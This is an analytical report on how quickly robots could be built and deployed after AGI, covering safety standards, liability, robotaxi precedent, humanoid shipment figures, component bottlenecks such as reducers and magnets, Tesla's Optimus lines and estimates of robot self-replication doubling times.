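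Amazon had dropped Blue Jay by February 2026 and gave no reason, so the robot may have been unreliable, too expensive or worse than another design. The 25% of item types it couldn't handle may have been part of the problem, since a warehouse that still needs people or other machines for a quarter of its range can't close its old stations. Amazon dropped it despite having more experience with warehouse robots than almost any other company and owning both the robots and the building. AI had helped cut the development time by about two-thirds, but this didn't guarantee that the robot would be worth keeping.

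Integration work could also limit a very large fleet. If an average site had 100 robots, a billion robots would need ten million sites, and at one person-year per site, setup would take ten million person-years. AI could do much of the planning, and robots could eventually move the shelves. General-purpose robots should also need less integration than today's machines, because they can use doors, tools and workbenches made for people. But the first sites would need experienced human engineers.

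### Safety rules for robots that can fall

Many robot makers and buyers follow safety standards published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has a 2025 edition that covers the robots and how companies install and use them. According to the proposal for a new standard, published by the British trade association MTA, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that have to balance, and the one for service robots, ISO 13482, doesn't cover industrial sites.

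A new standard, ISO 25785-1, should fill the gap. It covers industrial robots that could become unstable without power, whether they move on two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was still a committee draft, an early stage at which experts comment before ISO's wider membership votes. Drafting began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company that takes part in the work. That would mean publication in mid-2028, though the website Humanoid Liability estimates 2027.

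Even then, the standard would not cover many of the workplaces in the fast forecasts. It applies only where public access is restricted or prohibited, and the draft leaves out the hazards of working underground, in freezers, in explosive atmospheres and with molten metal, so robots in mines and foundries would need other rules. A second part, on integrating balancing robots into a workplace, is still to come. For homes, shops and other non-industrial places, ISO is revising ISO 13482. The new edition, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by June.

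An employer can use humanoids before the standards are ready, as GXO and CATL have done, but must then judge the danger of falls with less guidance. The lack of standards is a much smaller obstacle for robots that don't have to balance because they have wide, stable bases.

Safety depends on the job as well as the robot. An arm that is safe when it moves cushions may be dangerous when it moves knives. Humanoid Liability notes that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 replaces the term "cobot", a robot that works beside people, with "collaborative applications". An employer therefore has to assess each use. If a general-purpose robot can learn a new job in an hour but the safety assessment takes two weeks, the assessment limits how quickly the robot can switch jobs.

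Rules also differ between countries. RobotToday's *Standards and Regulations* says China is the only country with a complete national standard specifically for humanoids, while North American certification focuses on the workspace. Chinese makers may therefore be able to deploy their robots on a large scale at home before they can export them.

### Liability and the people already there

If a robot drops a crate on somebody, the fault could lie with its manufacturer, the developer of its control policy, the installer, the employer or a remote supervisor. Insurers would want accident records before pricing that risk. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot causes fewer than one serious accident per million hours takes about three million accident-free hours, or 300 days for a fleet of 500 robots working 20 hours a day. A major change to the control policy would make the old record less relevant,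 so the frequent updates that help robots improve could also make them harder to insure.

Workers may resist too. Early robots depend on the people around them to clear jams, reset tasks and record demonstrations, and employees who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to help. In Binder's model, however, the rush to build robots and factories initially raises factory pay, so more people would plausibly have industrial jobs during the boom. That might reduce resistance in manufacturing regions, but it would do little for hotel cleaners or warehouse packers elsewhere.

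### What robotaxis took

Driverless taxis are the best precedent for a robot that worked in demonstrations long before it became common. The early dates come from Waymo's timeline and *Waymo is Opening Its Fully Driverless Service to the General Public*, a 2020 announcement by John Krafcik, then the company's chief executive.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Google starts the project that became Waymo |
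| 2015 | A blind passenger takes the first fully driverless ride on public roads, in Austin |
| 2017 | Selected passengers begin using the cars in Phoenix |
| October 2020 | Driverless service opens to the general public in Phoenix |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 cars serve 15 US metropolitan areas |

The fleet figure comes from *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). The number of areas comes from *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026), which puts the fleet at up to 4,500. By either count, Waymo took 11 years to go from its first driverless ride to a few thousand cars.

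Growth may now be much faster. Waymo plans to use some of the $5 billion it recently borrowed to expand its fleet to 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, which would mean doubling it about every six months. Stumpf (2026) points out in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company needs more remote operators as well as more cars.

Waymo spent most of its first 11 years, from 2009 to 2020, making the technology reliable, and better AI might have shortened that period considerably. The six years since 2020 are a better guide to how long a working robot takes to spread, although Waymo's cars kept improving during that time.

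General-purpose robots could spread faster than robotaxis in some places, such as warehouses, where a robot behind a fence can drop a box without hurting anyone and its owner doesn't need permission from a city. Robotaxis travel at speeds that can kill, among people who never agreed to take part in a trial. But Waymo only had to master driving, and it could put its equipment in cars that other companies already knew how to build. Makers of humanoids are still trying to develop durable hands, and a robot that works in thousands of homes would have to deal with a much wider range of tasks and accidents.

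### Binder's reply

Binder accepts that employers would need time to adopt robots, but argues that this would only delay an industrial explosion. He writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and that compared with this uncertainty, "a few years of diffusion is a rounding error". He also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, because they could adapt to existing workplaces. Businesses and consumers adopted generative AI faster than they had adopted personal computers or the internet.

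Generative AI is a weak comparison for physical work. A person can start using a chatbot in minutes on a device they already own, while a robot has to be built, delivered, insured and fitted into a workplace. Skilled labourers are a better comparison, but only for robots that can learn a job and move safely among people with little preparation.

His argument about regulation is more convincing. If one US state banned the robots, investors could build in another, and if the United States gave them up while China did not, China would gain a much larger industrial base. Even if some hotels and hospitals didn't adopt robots, an industrial explosion could start in new factories designed for machines, in a place with permissive rules and no existing workforce to replace. But investors would want to see robots work reliably before paying for such factories, and most of that evidence would have to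 come from ordinary workplaces.

If the number of robots doubles every year, a five-year delay leaves 1/32 as many robots on any given date, but the fleet still reaches a billion five years later than it would have. That delay is small over a century, but it could change the answer for an employer, government or worker who wants to know whether billions of robots will follow within a few years of AGI.

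## How many robots could factories make, and how soon?

Makers will probably ship a little over 50,000 humanoids in 2026. Maintaining a fleet of three billion robots that each last three years would require a billion new ones a year, about 20,000 times as many. Estimates of how fast production could grow differ enormously. Denain and Rivière suggest that if robots became able to do most manual jobs at the end of 2027, factories could be making 5–10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Todd thinks a billion a year might be possible within five years. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, has guessed that reaching a billion a year would take about one year if superintelligent AI (AI far better than people at thinking work) were in charge.

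### Output today

Denain and Rivière estimated how many robots of each kind the world made in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022.

| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

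Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners. Among the fast-growing types, quadrupeds, which companies buy mainly for inspection and security, have the most reliable trend. Arms are a mature market, but their growth has sped up before, when China's factories began buying them in large numbers in the 2010s.

Humanoid output has kept growing quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year and projects over 50,000 for the full year. The firm counted over 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, and output will have doubled roughly every seven months since 2025.

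Nobody has an exact count of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one estimate of 19,100 and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, up 432% from a year earlier. That is more than fivefold growth, while Counterpoint estimates slightly less than fourfold. The rates differ partly because the two firms' figures imply different totals for the first half of 2025, about 4,700 for IDC and 5,500 for Counterpoint, and a difference of 800 robots can noticeably change the growth rate when the base is this small.

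A single product can also significantly affect global shipments. The Chinese maker UBTECH's share of shipments rose from 4.4% in the first half of 2026 to 19.8% in the third quarter, helped by a new series of robots for greeting visitors. That works out to about 1,000 robots in the first six months and 3,200 in the next three, an increase that accounts for roughly half of the rise in quarterly shipments worldwide.

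Early doublings also need little factory space. At the factory density that Denain and Rivière assume, the world's 2025 output of humanoids could be built in about 180,000 square feet, or two and a half football pitches. The industry could double its output by taking over another building of that size. But going from 5 million robots a year to 10 million would take about ten more factories as large as Tesla's in Texas.

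Finally, few of today's humanoids go to the kinds of buyers who matter for the forecast. Counterpoint found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and data collection. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses, or about 4,000 robots combined.

If the six-month doubling continued to 2031, the world would have about 75 million humanoids, a figure that Denain and Rivière consider very speculative. Market researchers expect much slower growth. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000 shipments a year by 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China, not counting robots that makers keep for their own use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). IDC's forecast implies growth of about 1.8-fold a year from 50,000 in 2026. These forecasts are for an ordinary market and don't cover a demand shock, the sudden large rise in demand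 that would follow if robots became able to do most manual jobs.

### When demand has jumped before

For that, Denain and Rivière looked at cases where war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The last column of the table shows growth after the shock divided by growth before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
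| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small video-guided drones, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | About 1.0-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

The range of growth ratios treated as typical, 1.4 to 2.2, leaves out the American rubber industry and the drone makers. The rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, even with huge government spending. The drone makers grew by a smaller ratio than the rubber industry, but they started in small workshops, with no purpose-built factories, and reached more than two million drones a year.

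To apply the ratios to humanoids, Denain and Rivière assume that growth slows to one doubling every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year, by the end of 2027, when the world would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Multiplying 2.5 by the ratios of 1.4 and 2.2 gives growth of 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. After three years at those rates, production would be 44 to 170 times higher, or very roughly 10–30 million humanoids a year.

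The top of that range is hard to believe because 5.5-fold growth is faster than anything in the table. The ratio comes mostly from industries that were growing slowly before their shock, and there is no good reason to think an industry that already more than doubles every year would speed up as much.

Robot production could grow faster or slower than the comparison with war suggests. A robot that could replace a worker would be worth far more to its buyers than a tank, so investors might spend more on removing each bottleneck than any wartime government did. But investors can't order a car company to stop making cars, as those governments could.

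### Building and staffing the factories

Output can't rise far above its current path until new factories open. A Chinese factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic when cost isn't a constraint. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai began trial production eight months after groundbreaking. In most Western countries, a similar project takes two years or more.

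Western companies can save time by refitting an existing car plant, which takes six to ten months in the United States. Ford took eight to ten months to convert a three-million-square-foot plant in Louisville from petrol cars to electric ones. Refitting is less of an advantage in China, where a new building goes up just as fast.

The estimate of how much floor space robots need comes from RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot factory run by Agility Robotics, the maker of Digit. Agility's target is 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that the factory will manage 60% of that, which is about 0.09 humanoids per square foot per year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a typical car factory. At that density, 10 million humanoids a year would take:

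- about 110 million square feet of factory, or 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas
- about 40,000 construction workers
- 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the factories afterwards

These are modest numbers. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, and companies could train people while the buildings go up. But the assumed density is 12 to 40 times what RoboFab has achieved. It makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, though that may be because Agility doesn't have enough orders to fill the factory. If real factories reached only a tenth of the assumed density, making 10 million robots would take 200 plants the size of the one in Texas and perhaps 400,000 builders. A country the size of China or the United States could still find that many people, though probably not in the first year.

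### Why gearboxes run out first

A factory also needs parts. Denain and Rivière divided the world's annual output of each part by the number one robot needs. The result is the most robots the world could make in a year if every one of those parts went into robots.

| Part | What it does | Humanoids a year | Quadrupeds a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | Gear down motors at joints that carry weight | 500,000 | 750,000 |
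| Cycloidal reducers | Do the same at joints such as elbows | 500,000 | – |
| Strain wave reducers | Do the same in tight spaces such as wrists | 1,000,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Torque sensors | Measure turning force | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | Measure joint angles | 1,250,000 | 2,500,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | Turn rotation into a strong straight push | 1,500,000 | – |
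| Ball screws and lead screws | Do the same for lighter loads | 2,500,000 each | – |
| Motion controllers | Coordinate the motors | 3,750,000 | 7,500,000 |
| Servo motors | Drive the joints | 4,545,000 | 10,000,000 |

Cameras, bearings, wiring and simple motion sensors are not in the table because the world already makes so many of them. Camera makers produce seven billion a year. Factories also make two billion kilowatt-hours of batteries a year, which is plenty unless robot production becomes very large. A billion humanoids a year, each with a two-kilowatt-hour battery, would use the entire supply.

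The lowest limits on robot production come from dividing the yearly output of a part by the number each robot needs. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so there are enough for 500,000 robots. It also makes about two million cycloidal reducers a year, which at four per robot is enough for the same number. That is ten times this year's shipments of humanoids.

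The real ceiling is lower because these robots have to share the supply of reducers with industrial arms. An industrial arm usually has six joints, so the 570,000 arms made in 2025 must have used roughly 3.4 million reducers of various kinds. Human-like hands could lower the ceiling much further, because this calculation assumes a fairly basic robot without very dexterous hands. If most makers copied Tesla's Optimus, which has dozens of actuators for its fingers, each robot could need three times as many reducers or more, and today's suppliers may not have the right machines to make reducers small enough for fingers.

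A simpler design would let factories make more robots. Planetary reducers go mainly into joints that bear the robot's weight, such as those in the thighs, so a robot with two arms on a wheeled base would need far fewer of them. Warehouses and light factories are likely to be among the first big buyers, and they mostly don't need robots with legs or nimble fingers.

Suppliers can also make more reducers. Making them requires micrometre precision, a thousand times coarser than the nanometre precision needed for computer chips, and doesn't require a clean room. Japanese companies have long led the market, but Chinese competitors accept lower profits and invest heavily, and many are close to both the robot makers and their own suppliers. Denain and Rivière expect output of reducers to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a shock. After a shock, they think it could rise 10- to 30-fold,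 enough for 5–15 million humanoids a year. To do that in three years, output would have to grow 2.2- to 3.1-fold annually. That is demanding, but other industries have grown about that fast, including American fighter plane production during the war.

Building a billion humanoids a year would require 2,000 times today's output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Output of the other parts in the table would also have to grow, to 220 times today's level even for servo motors, the most plentiful part listed.

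### Magnets and export controls

The table includes motors but not the magnets inside them. Compact, powerful motors use magnets made from neodymium, a rare-earth metal, often with a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them strong when hot. China makes around nine-tenths of the world's supply of these magnets. In April 2025 its government began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them, and Musk told investors the same month that the rules were affecting Optimus.

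If a humanoid needs three kilograms of these magnets, making ten million robots a year would take 30,000 tonnes, perhaps a tenth of what the world now produces annually. That would push up prices but not stop production. Making a billion robots a year would take three million tonnes, at least ten times current output, so mines and refineries would have to grow along with the robot factories, and a new mine usually takes much longer to open than a factory.

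Export controls affect where companies build robots more than how many they can build. Chinese makers don't need an export licence to buy Chinese magnets, and by IDC's count they already have 95% of the humanoid market. A strict ban would hurt Tesla and Figure badly but might slow global production only a little. Western companies could respond by buying magnets from new plants outside China, or by designing motors without the controlled metals, though such motors tend to be heavier or less tolerant of heat.

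### The end of 2030

Denain and Rivière then combined the limits on factories and parts. In their scenario, the shock comes at the end of 2027 and companies spend much of 2028 building capacity. This leaves about two years of rapid growth for robots that need special factories. The figures are yearly production rates at the end of 2030.

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Only if things go unusually well |
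|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | About 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid estimates are lower than the 10–30 million from the wartime comparison because of the lost year and the shortage of reducers. Passing 15 million would require suppliers to expand very quickly, and robot makers would probably have to settle for simple hands.

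Even 10 million robots a year is small compared with the world's manual workforce. Fewer than 10 million humanoids would exist at the end of 2030, because factories would have built most of them in the previous year or so.

These figures assume that ordinary people run everything. Denain and Rivière also mostly leave out robots helping to build robots, which they expect to matter only after the first waves of production. Their figures are best read as an estimate of what today's industry could produce with unlimited orders.

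### What car factories could make

Todd's much higher estimate is based on car production. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each weigh 135 billion kilograms. A humanoid weighs about 80 kilograms, so that equals the weight of 1.7 billion robots. Todd assumes half the capacity is lost in switching from cars to robots, which leaves about 840 million robots a year, or roughly a billion.

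A billion humanoids would weigh 80 million tonnes, well under the weight of the cars the world makes each year, so the total quantity of material is not a problem.

But weight is a poor measure of how much work goes into a machine. Much of a car's weight is in large pieces of steel, which a press can stamp out in seconds. A humanoid is mostly joints, each with a motor, a gearbox, sensors and wiring in a small space, and a body press can't cut the gears. Comparing cars with robots by number of parts (about 10,000 for Optimus and commonly put at 30,000 for a car) or by the factory densities above gives far lower answers.

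| What the comparison holds constant | Robots in place of one car | Robots a year from all car plants |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 19 | 1.7 billion |
| Weight, with half the capacity lost (Todd) | 9 | 840 million |
| Number of parts | 3 | 270 million |
| Factory floor | 0.9 | 81 million |

The floor-space figure may be too low, since a robot takes up much less room than a car and its assembly line could be more compact. But the estimates vary widely, and the car industry's capacity could make anywhere from under 100 million to a billion robots a year. People would also still want cars. If only half of the plants switched to robots, every figure in the last column would fall by half.

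Todd asked readers who know about manufacturing for their views, and one strongly disagreed. In this reader's experience, the final factory is very rarely the bottleneck. A big car plant depends on rings of suppliers across a region, and a shortage of one part can shut it down. The reader added that electric cars are simple and tolerate errors, whereas a humanoid has many joints that need calibrating together. Comparable machines, such as surgical robots, are still largely built by hand, and the reader thought moving from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

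The point about suppliers fits what Denain and Rivière found about reducers. The 20-year estimate now looks too pessimistic. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times. Unitree sells a child-sized one for $13,500, a price that would be impossible if technicians had to build it like a surgical robot. Those robots can't do most manual jobs, though, and AgiBot itself describes a working prototype, a design fit for mass production and a reliable supply chain as "entirely separate challenges".

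Todd acknowledged that conversion might not work. He calculated that if production only doubled every year, as Tesla's car output did in many years, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. He expected AI to help, and guessed that a scale-up directed by superintelligent AI could be two to ten times faster than any in history.

### A test in Fremont

Tesla is now trying the kind of conversion Todd had in mind. In mid-2026 it reported that it had shut down the Model S and Model X lines at its factory in Fremont, California, and begun building an Optimus line in their place. Production started by late October. Musk said the new line could make a million robots a year and would probably take "a year, maybe longer" to reach that rate, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026).

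Tesla used to list the capacity of those two car lines as 100,000 cars a year. A million robots a year would be ten for every car, which is almost exactly Todd's ratio and about eleven times the floor-space figure. If Fremont reaches that rate, the estimate of 81 million robots from the world's car plants is far too low, at least for final assembly. Todd's figure is about ten times too high if output levels off at around 100,000 robots a year.

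So far the test has shown only that the building work is quick. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) notes that Tesla calls this stage an "Early Ramp". Tesla's October update gave no production target. At full capacity, the line would have to make about 19,000 robots a week. On an earlier earnings call, Musk warned investors that Optimus would be the hardest product Tesla had ever tried to scale up, because every part is new. When Tesla started making electric cars, it could buy wheels, mirrors and windscreens from existing suppliers, but Optimus had "no supply chain", so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself.

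Using car plants to measure capacity leaves out the supply of specialised parts. If Optimus needed the same mix of reducers as Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid, one full line in Fremont would use twice the world's current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Tesla can avoid some of this demand with a different design, but it would then need similar quantities of other specialised parts, such as roller screws.

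Tesla is building an even larger plant in Texas. Construction began at the end of March 2026, and most of the main steel frame was up by September, according to *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026). Tesla eventually plans to make 10 million robots a year there, as many as Denain and Rivière consider plausible for the whole world at the end of 2030. If the building is about the size of Tesla's existing Texas factory, meeting that target would require making 20 times as many robots per square foot as they assume.

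By early 2028, output from Tesla's Fremont line should be useful evidence of how fast factories can make robots. Denain and Rivière expect that, without a demand shock, the world will be making about 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027. If this one line were running at several times that rate, it would show that their factory estimates are too cautious. Low output would be harder to interpret, because Tesla might deliberately slow the line while it works on the hands or until it has robots that customers want to buy.

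### How many years to a billion?

The forecasts are easier to compare as growth rates. If production grows by the same factor *g* every year,

years = ln(target / start) / ln(*g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Going from 50,000 robots a year to a billion means growing 20,000-fold.

| Growth each year | Where the rate comes from | Years to a billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Todd's lower bound, from large companies | 38 |
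| 1.8-fold | IDC's forecast for humanoids up to 2030 | 17 |
| 2-fold | Tesla's car production in many years | 14 |
| 2.8-fold | US fighter planes in the Second World War | 9.6 |
| 3.1-fold | Counterpoint's projection for humanoids in 2026 | 8.8 |
| 4.65-fold | US synthetic rubber in the Second World War | 6.4 |
| 10-fold | Kokotajlo's guess for a wartime effort run by people | 4.3 |

The starting point matters much less than the growth rate. If factories were already making 500,000 robots a year when the shock came, growth at the pace of fighter plane production would get to a billion only about two years sooner.

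Todd's estimate and the Epoch AI study's are closer than they look. If production reaches 5–10 million robots a year at the end of 2030, as Denain and Rivière think plausible, and then grows 2.8-fold a year, it would pass a billion a year between mid-2035 and early 2036, about eight years after the shock. At the rubber industry's pace of growth, it would take about six years, and Todd's five years would require even faster growth.

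All of these dates assume that the growth continues. Four years at the rubber industry's pace would multiply output by about 470, far less than 20,000, and American weapons production fell sharply after the war. The last few doublings also add many more robots than the first. A billion robots a year would cost $10 trillion at $10,000 each, and at $30,000 each they would cost about a quarter of the world's current economic output. Buyers might well pay that for robots that replace workers, but the industry would draw metal, machine tools and skilled people away from almost everything else.

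The tenfold rate has the weakest support. Kokotajlo himself read the wartime record as showing that combat aircraft output rose about tenfold within the first year or two and then roughly doubled every year. Tenfold growth for two years followed by yearly doubling would take 9.6 years to reach a billion robots, the same as steady growth at the fighter planes' pace. Todd replied that even wartime production didn't grow tenfold every year for five years.

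Kokotajlo's other guess, a billion robots a year within about a year of superintelligence, assumes that AI directs all the work and that governments waive the usual permits. Starting from 50,000 a year, production would have to double every 25 or 26 days. A new factory takes at least six months to build even in China, so nearly all of those robots would have to come from existing buildings and machines, with AI finding ways to make gearboxes and motors on equipment designed for other things. Kokotajlo called these figures wild guesses, but he found it easier to imagine things going faster than slower. Denain and Rivière's study leaves out superintelligence, so it can't settle whether he is right, but it does show which steps AI would have to shorten the most: making precision gearboxes, and installing and testing machines in a new factory.

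## How fast could the number of robots grow once robots build robots?

Once robots can do all the work of making more robots, their number could double about once a year, according to estimates by Forethought and Binder. Growth would start more slowly because today's economy mostly produces things other than machines. In Binder's model of the United States, electricity output takes about four years to double for the first time and about two for the second. Both estimates assume robots that can already replace human workers, so they aren't evidence that such robots are close.

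### What would copy itself

A humanoid could fit a reducer into another humanoid's knee, but it would need a grinding machine to make the reducer. The grinding machine has bearings, motors and a heavy iron base. The iron comes from a foundry, which needs ore and electricity, and the power station that supplies the foundry needs turbines and transformers. The self-copying system is therefore the whole collection of mines, foundries, power stations, chip plants and factories, with machines doing the work in all of them.

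For a few years, the number of robots can grow faster than the industries they depend on if robot makers take steel, motors and power away from other uses. Denain and Rivière's production forecasts mostly cover this early period. After that, the number of robots can't grow much faster than the slowest-growing of those industries.

Today a shortage of workers keeps the stock of factories and machines from growing quickly. If the United States doubled its factories, it would not have the people to staff the new ones. According to Binder, Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of their investment replaces worn-out buildings and machines. If factory owners could buy robot workers made in other factories, they would have good reason to reinvest far more.

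### A head start from AI-directed workers

Forethought expects physical output to rise before the robots are ready, because AI would watch manual workers through phones and other sensors, advise each of them, and coordinate large projects. It estimates the increase by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Reason | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | A firm's best workers produce 1.5–2 times the average | 2-fold |
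| Better-run organisations | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average | 3-fold |
| More manual workers | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to manual work | 2-fold |

The product is 12, which Forethought rounds down to 10. This is a one-time gain, because people can only work so efficiently.

Tenfold looks too high. The first two gains overlap, since top firms are more productive partly because they have better workers. Part 3 of Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), also reports much smaller differences between factories. A plant at the 90th percentile of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and AI could plausibly close only about a third of that gap. The figures may measure different things, because a firm can triple its output per worker just by owning more machines.

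Extra workers also need extra machines. Binder's growth rates imply that running every American plant every hour of the week would only about double the output of today's equipment. Doubling output would still let people build the first robot factories sooner.

### How long would the first doubling take?

Forethought estimates the first robot doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of AI that controls robots as skillfully as people control their bodies.

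Forethought has more confidence in a method that compares the value of factories with the value of what they make. A factory worth $1 billion that produces $1 billion worth of new equipment a year can reproduce its own value in one year. For all US manufacturing in 2022, Forethought gives $2.6 billion of output from $5.4 billion of physical capital, which implies a doubling time of about two years. Both figures must be meant as trillions, but the ratio is the same. The Economic Report of the President (2025), in its table *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry*, puts manufacturing's value added (its output minus the inputs it bought) at $2,684.5 billion. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces government data, lists $579 billion of capital for hotels and other accommodation alone, so all of manufacturing can't have had only $5.4 billion.

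Forethought then makes four adjustments:

- Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which adds a little time.
- About half the cost of making equipment is human labour, and robots would cost something too, though probably less.
- Factories without people can run day and night, which should more than make up for the cost of the robots.
- Better management by AI could make the factories two to four times as productive.

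The last adjustment lowers the estimate from about two years to "roughly 1 year or less". Without that adjustment, if new machines started making more machines immediately, the doubling time would be 1.4 years (two years times the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69), but wear would lengthen it.

The calculation has two larger problems. About $1.28 trillion of the output was non-durable goods such as food, medicines and fuel, so many plants would need different equipment before they could make machines. The calculation also leaves out the capital in the mines and power stations that supply manufacturing.

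Forethought's other method is to estimate how quickly a humanoid could earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That is too fast, because the price includes only a small part of the cost of a factory. An owner might spread this cost over ten years of production. If the number of factories had to double in one year, the robots made that year would have to cover the whole cost, so that part of the price would rise tenfold. For a doubling time of T years, the reasoning amounts to

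$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − s + 10s / T)

where s is the factory's share of the robot's price. If s is a fifth, T is 1.1 years. If the factory accounts for the whole price, T is two years. (Forethought says robots would produce six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8, which makes little difference.)

Building faster also costs more. A new factory now takes one to two years to build, but doubling the number of robots in five months would require finishing factories in weeks. Forethought thinks these penalties become small at a doubling time of about two years, so it raises its estimate from five months to one or two years. Finally, it assumes that half of a robot's cost today goes to human mental work, which AI would do almost for free. That lowers the estimate to about a year or less.

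The doubling time also depends heavily on the robot's speed and price. At a quarter of human speed and 20 hours a day, a robot would do only about $36,500 worth of work a year. With s at a fifth, the doubling time would be 3.7 years for a $100,000 robot and 1.7 years for a $30,000 one.

Forethought estimates the first doubling time as "on the order of a year" in its main text, but "on the order of a few years" at the end of its appendix. It also notes in the appendix that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years, which fits the longer estimate better. Going from a million robots to a billion would take about ten years if the number doubled every year, but about thirty if it doubled every three years.

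### Would later doublings be faster?

If robots and the factories that make them became half as expensive to build, the same effort would produce twice as many, and the growth rate would double. Forethought uses experience curves, which relate costs to production, to estimate how much production must grow before this happens. Costs have halved after one to 2.5 doublings of production in hardware industries, two to ten in energy, and about three in the economy as a whole. The investment firm ARK Invest puts the figure for robots at one doubling but hasn't published its data. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

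If it doubles after every k doublings and the first doubling takes T years, then after n doublings the next one takes

T × 2^(−n/k)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 hours | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years |
| 5 | 15 weeks | 5.8 years |
| 13.5 | 33 weeks | 8.0 years |
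| Cost never falls | 1 year | 10 years |

The 13.5 corresponds to costs falling 5% per doubling, roughly what Unitree's accounts suggest for humanoids so far. On that curve, the acceleration saves two years out of ten. The top row is not believable, since nobody could build a world's worth of factories in 17 hours. Forethought also acknowledges that factories or power stations could slow overall growth if they became cheaper more slowly than robots.

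Forethought uses animals to estimate the maximum speed at which robots could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it concludes that robot doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks. Some bacteria double within hours, but Forethought considers them too simple to build up to complex machines.

The speed at which flies and rats reproduce is weak evidence about industry, because they eat food that other organisms have already made and can't smelt steel or make computer chips. They show that something with a brain can copy itself in days, but a system of factories might be slower or faster.

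Forethought also checks whether the Earth could support enough robots for their doubling time to fall that far. It estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 100 trillion humanoids at 100 watts each, about a billion times as many as had ever been built. Extending the experience curves that far gives doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on the curve. A doubling time of less than a second is implausible, which is a good reason not to extend an experience curve over a billionfold increase in production.

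### What the input-output tables add

Binder's estimate uses much more detailed data. Every five years the US Census Bureau asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into input-output tables. The latest detailed set, for 2017, covers about 400 industries. The aluminium figures, for example, include the electricity, ore and machining that go into each dollar's worth of metal. Other tables list the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

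The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

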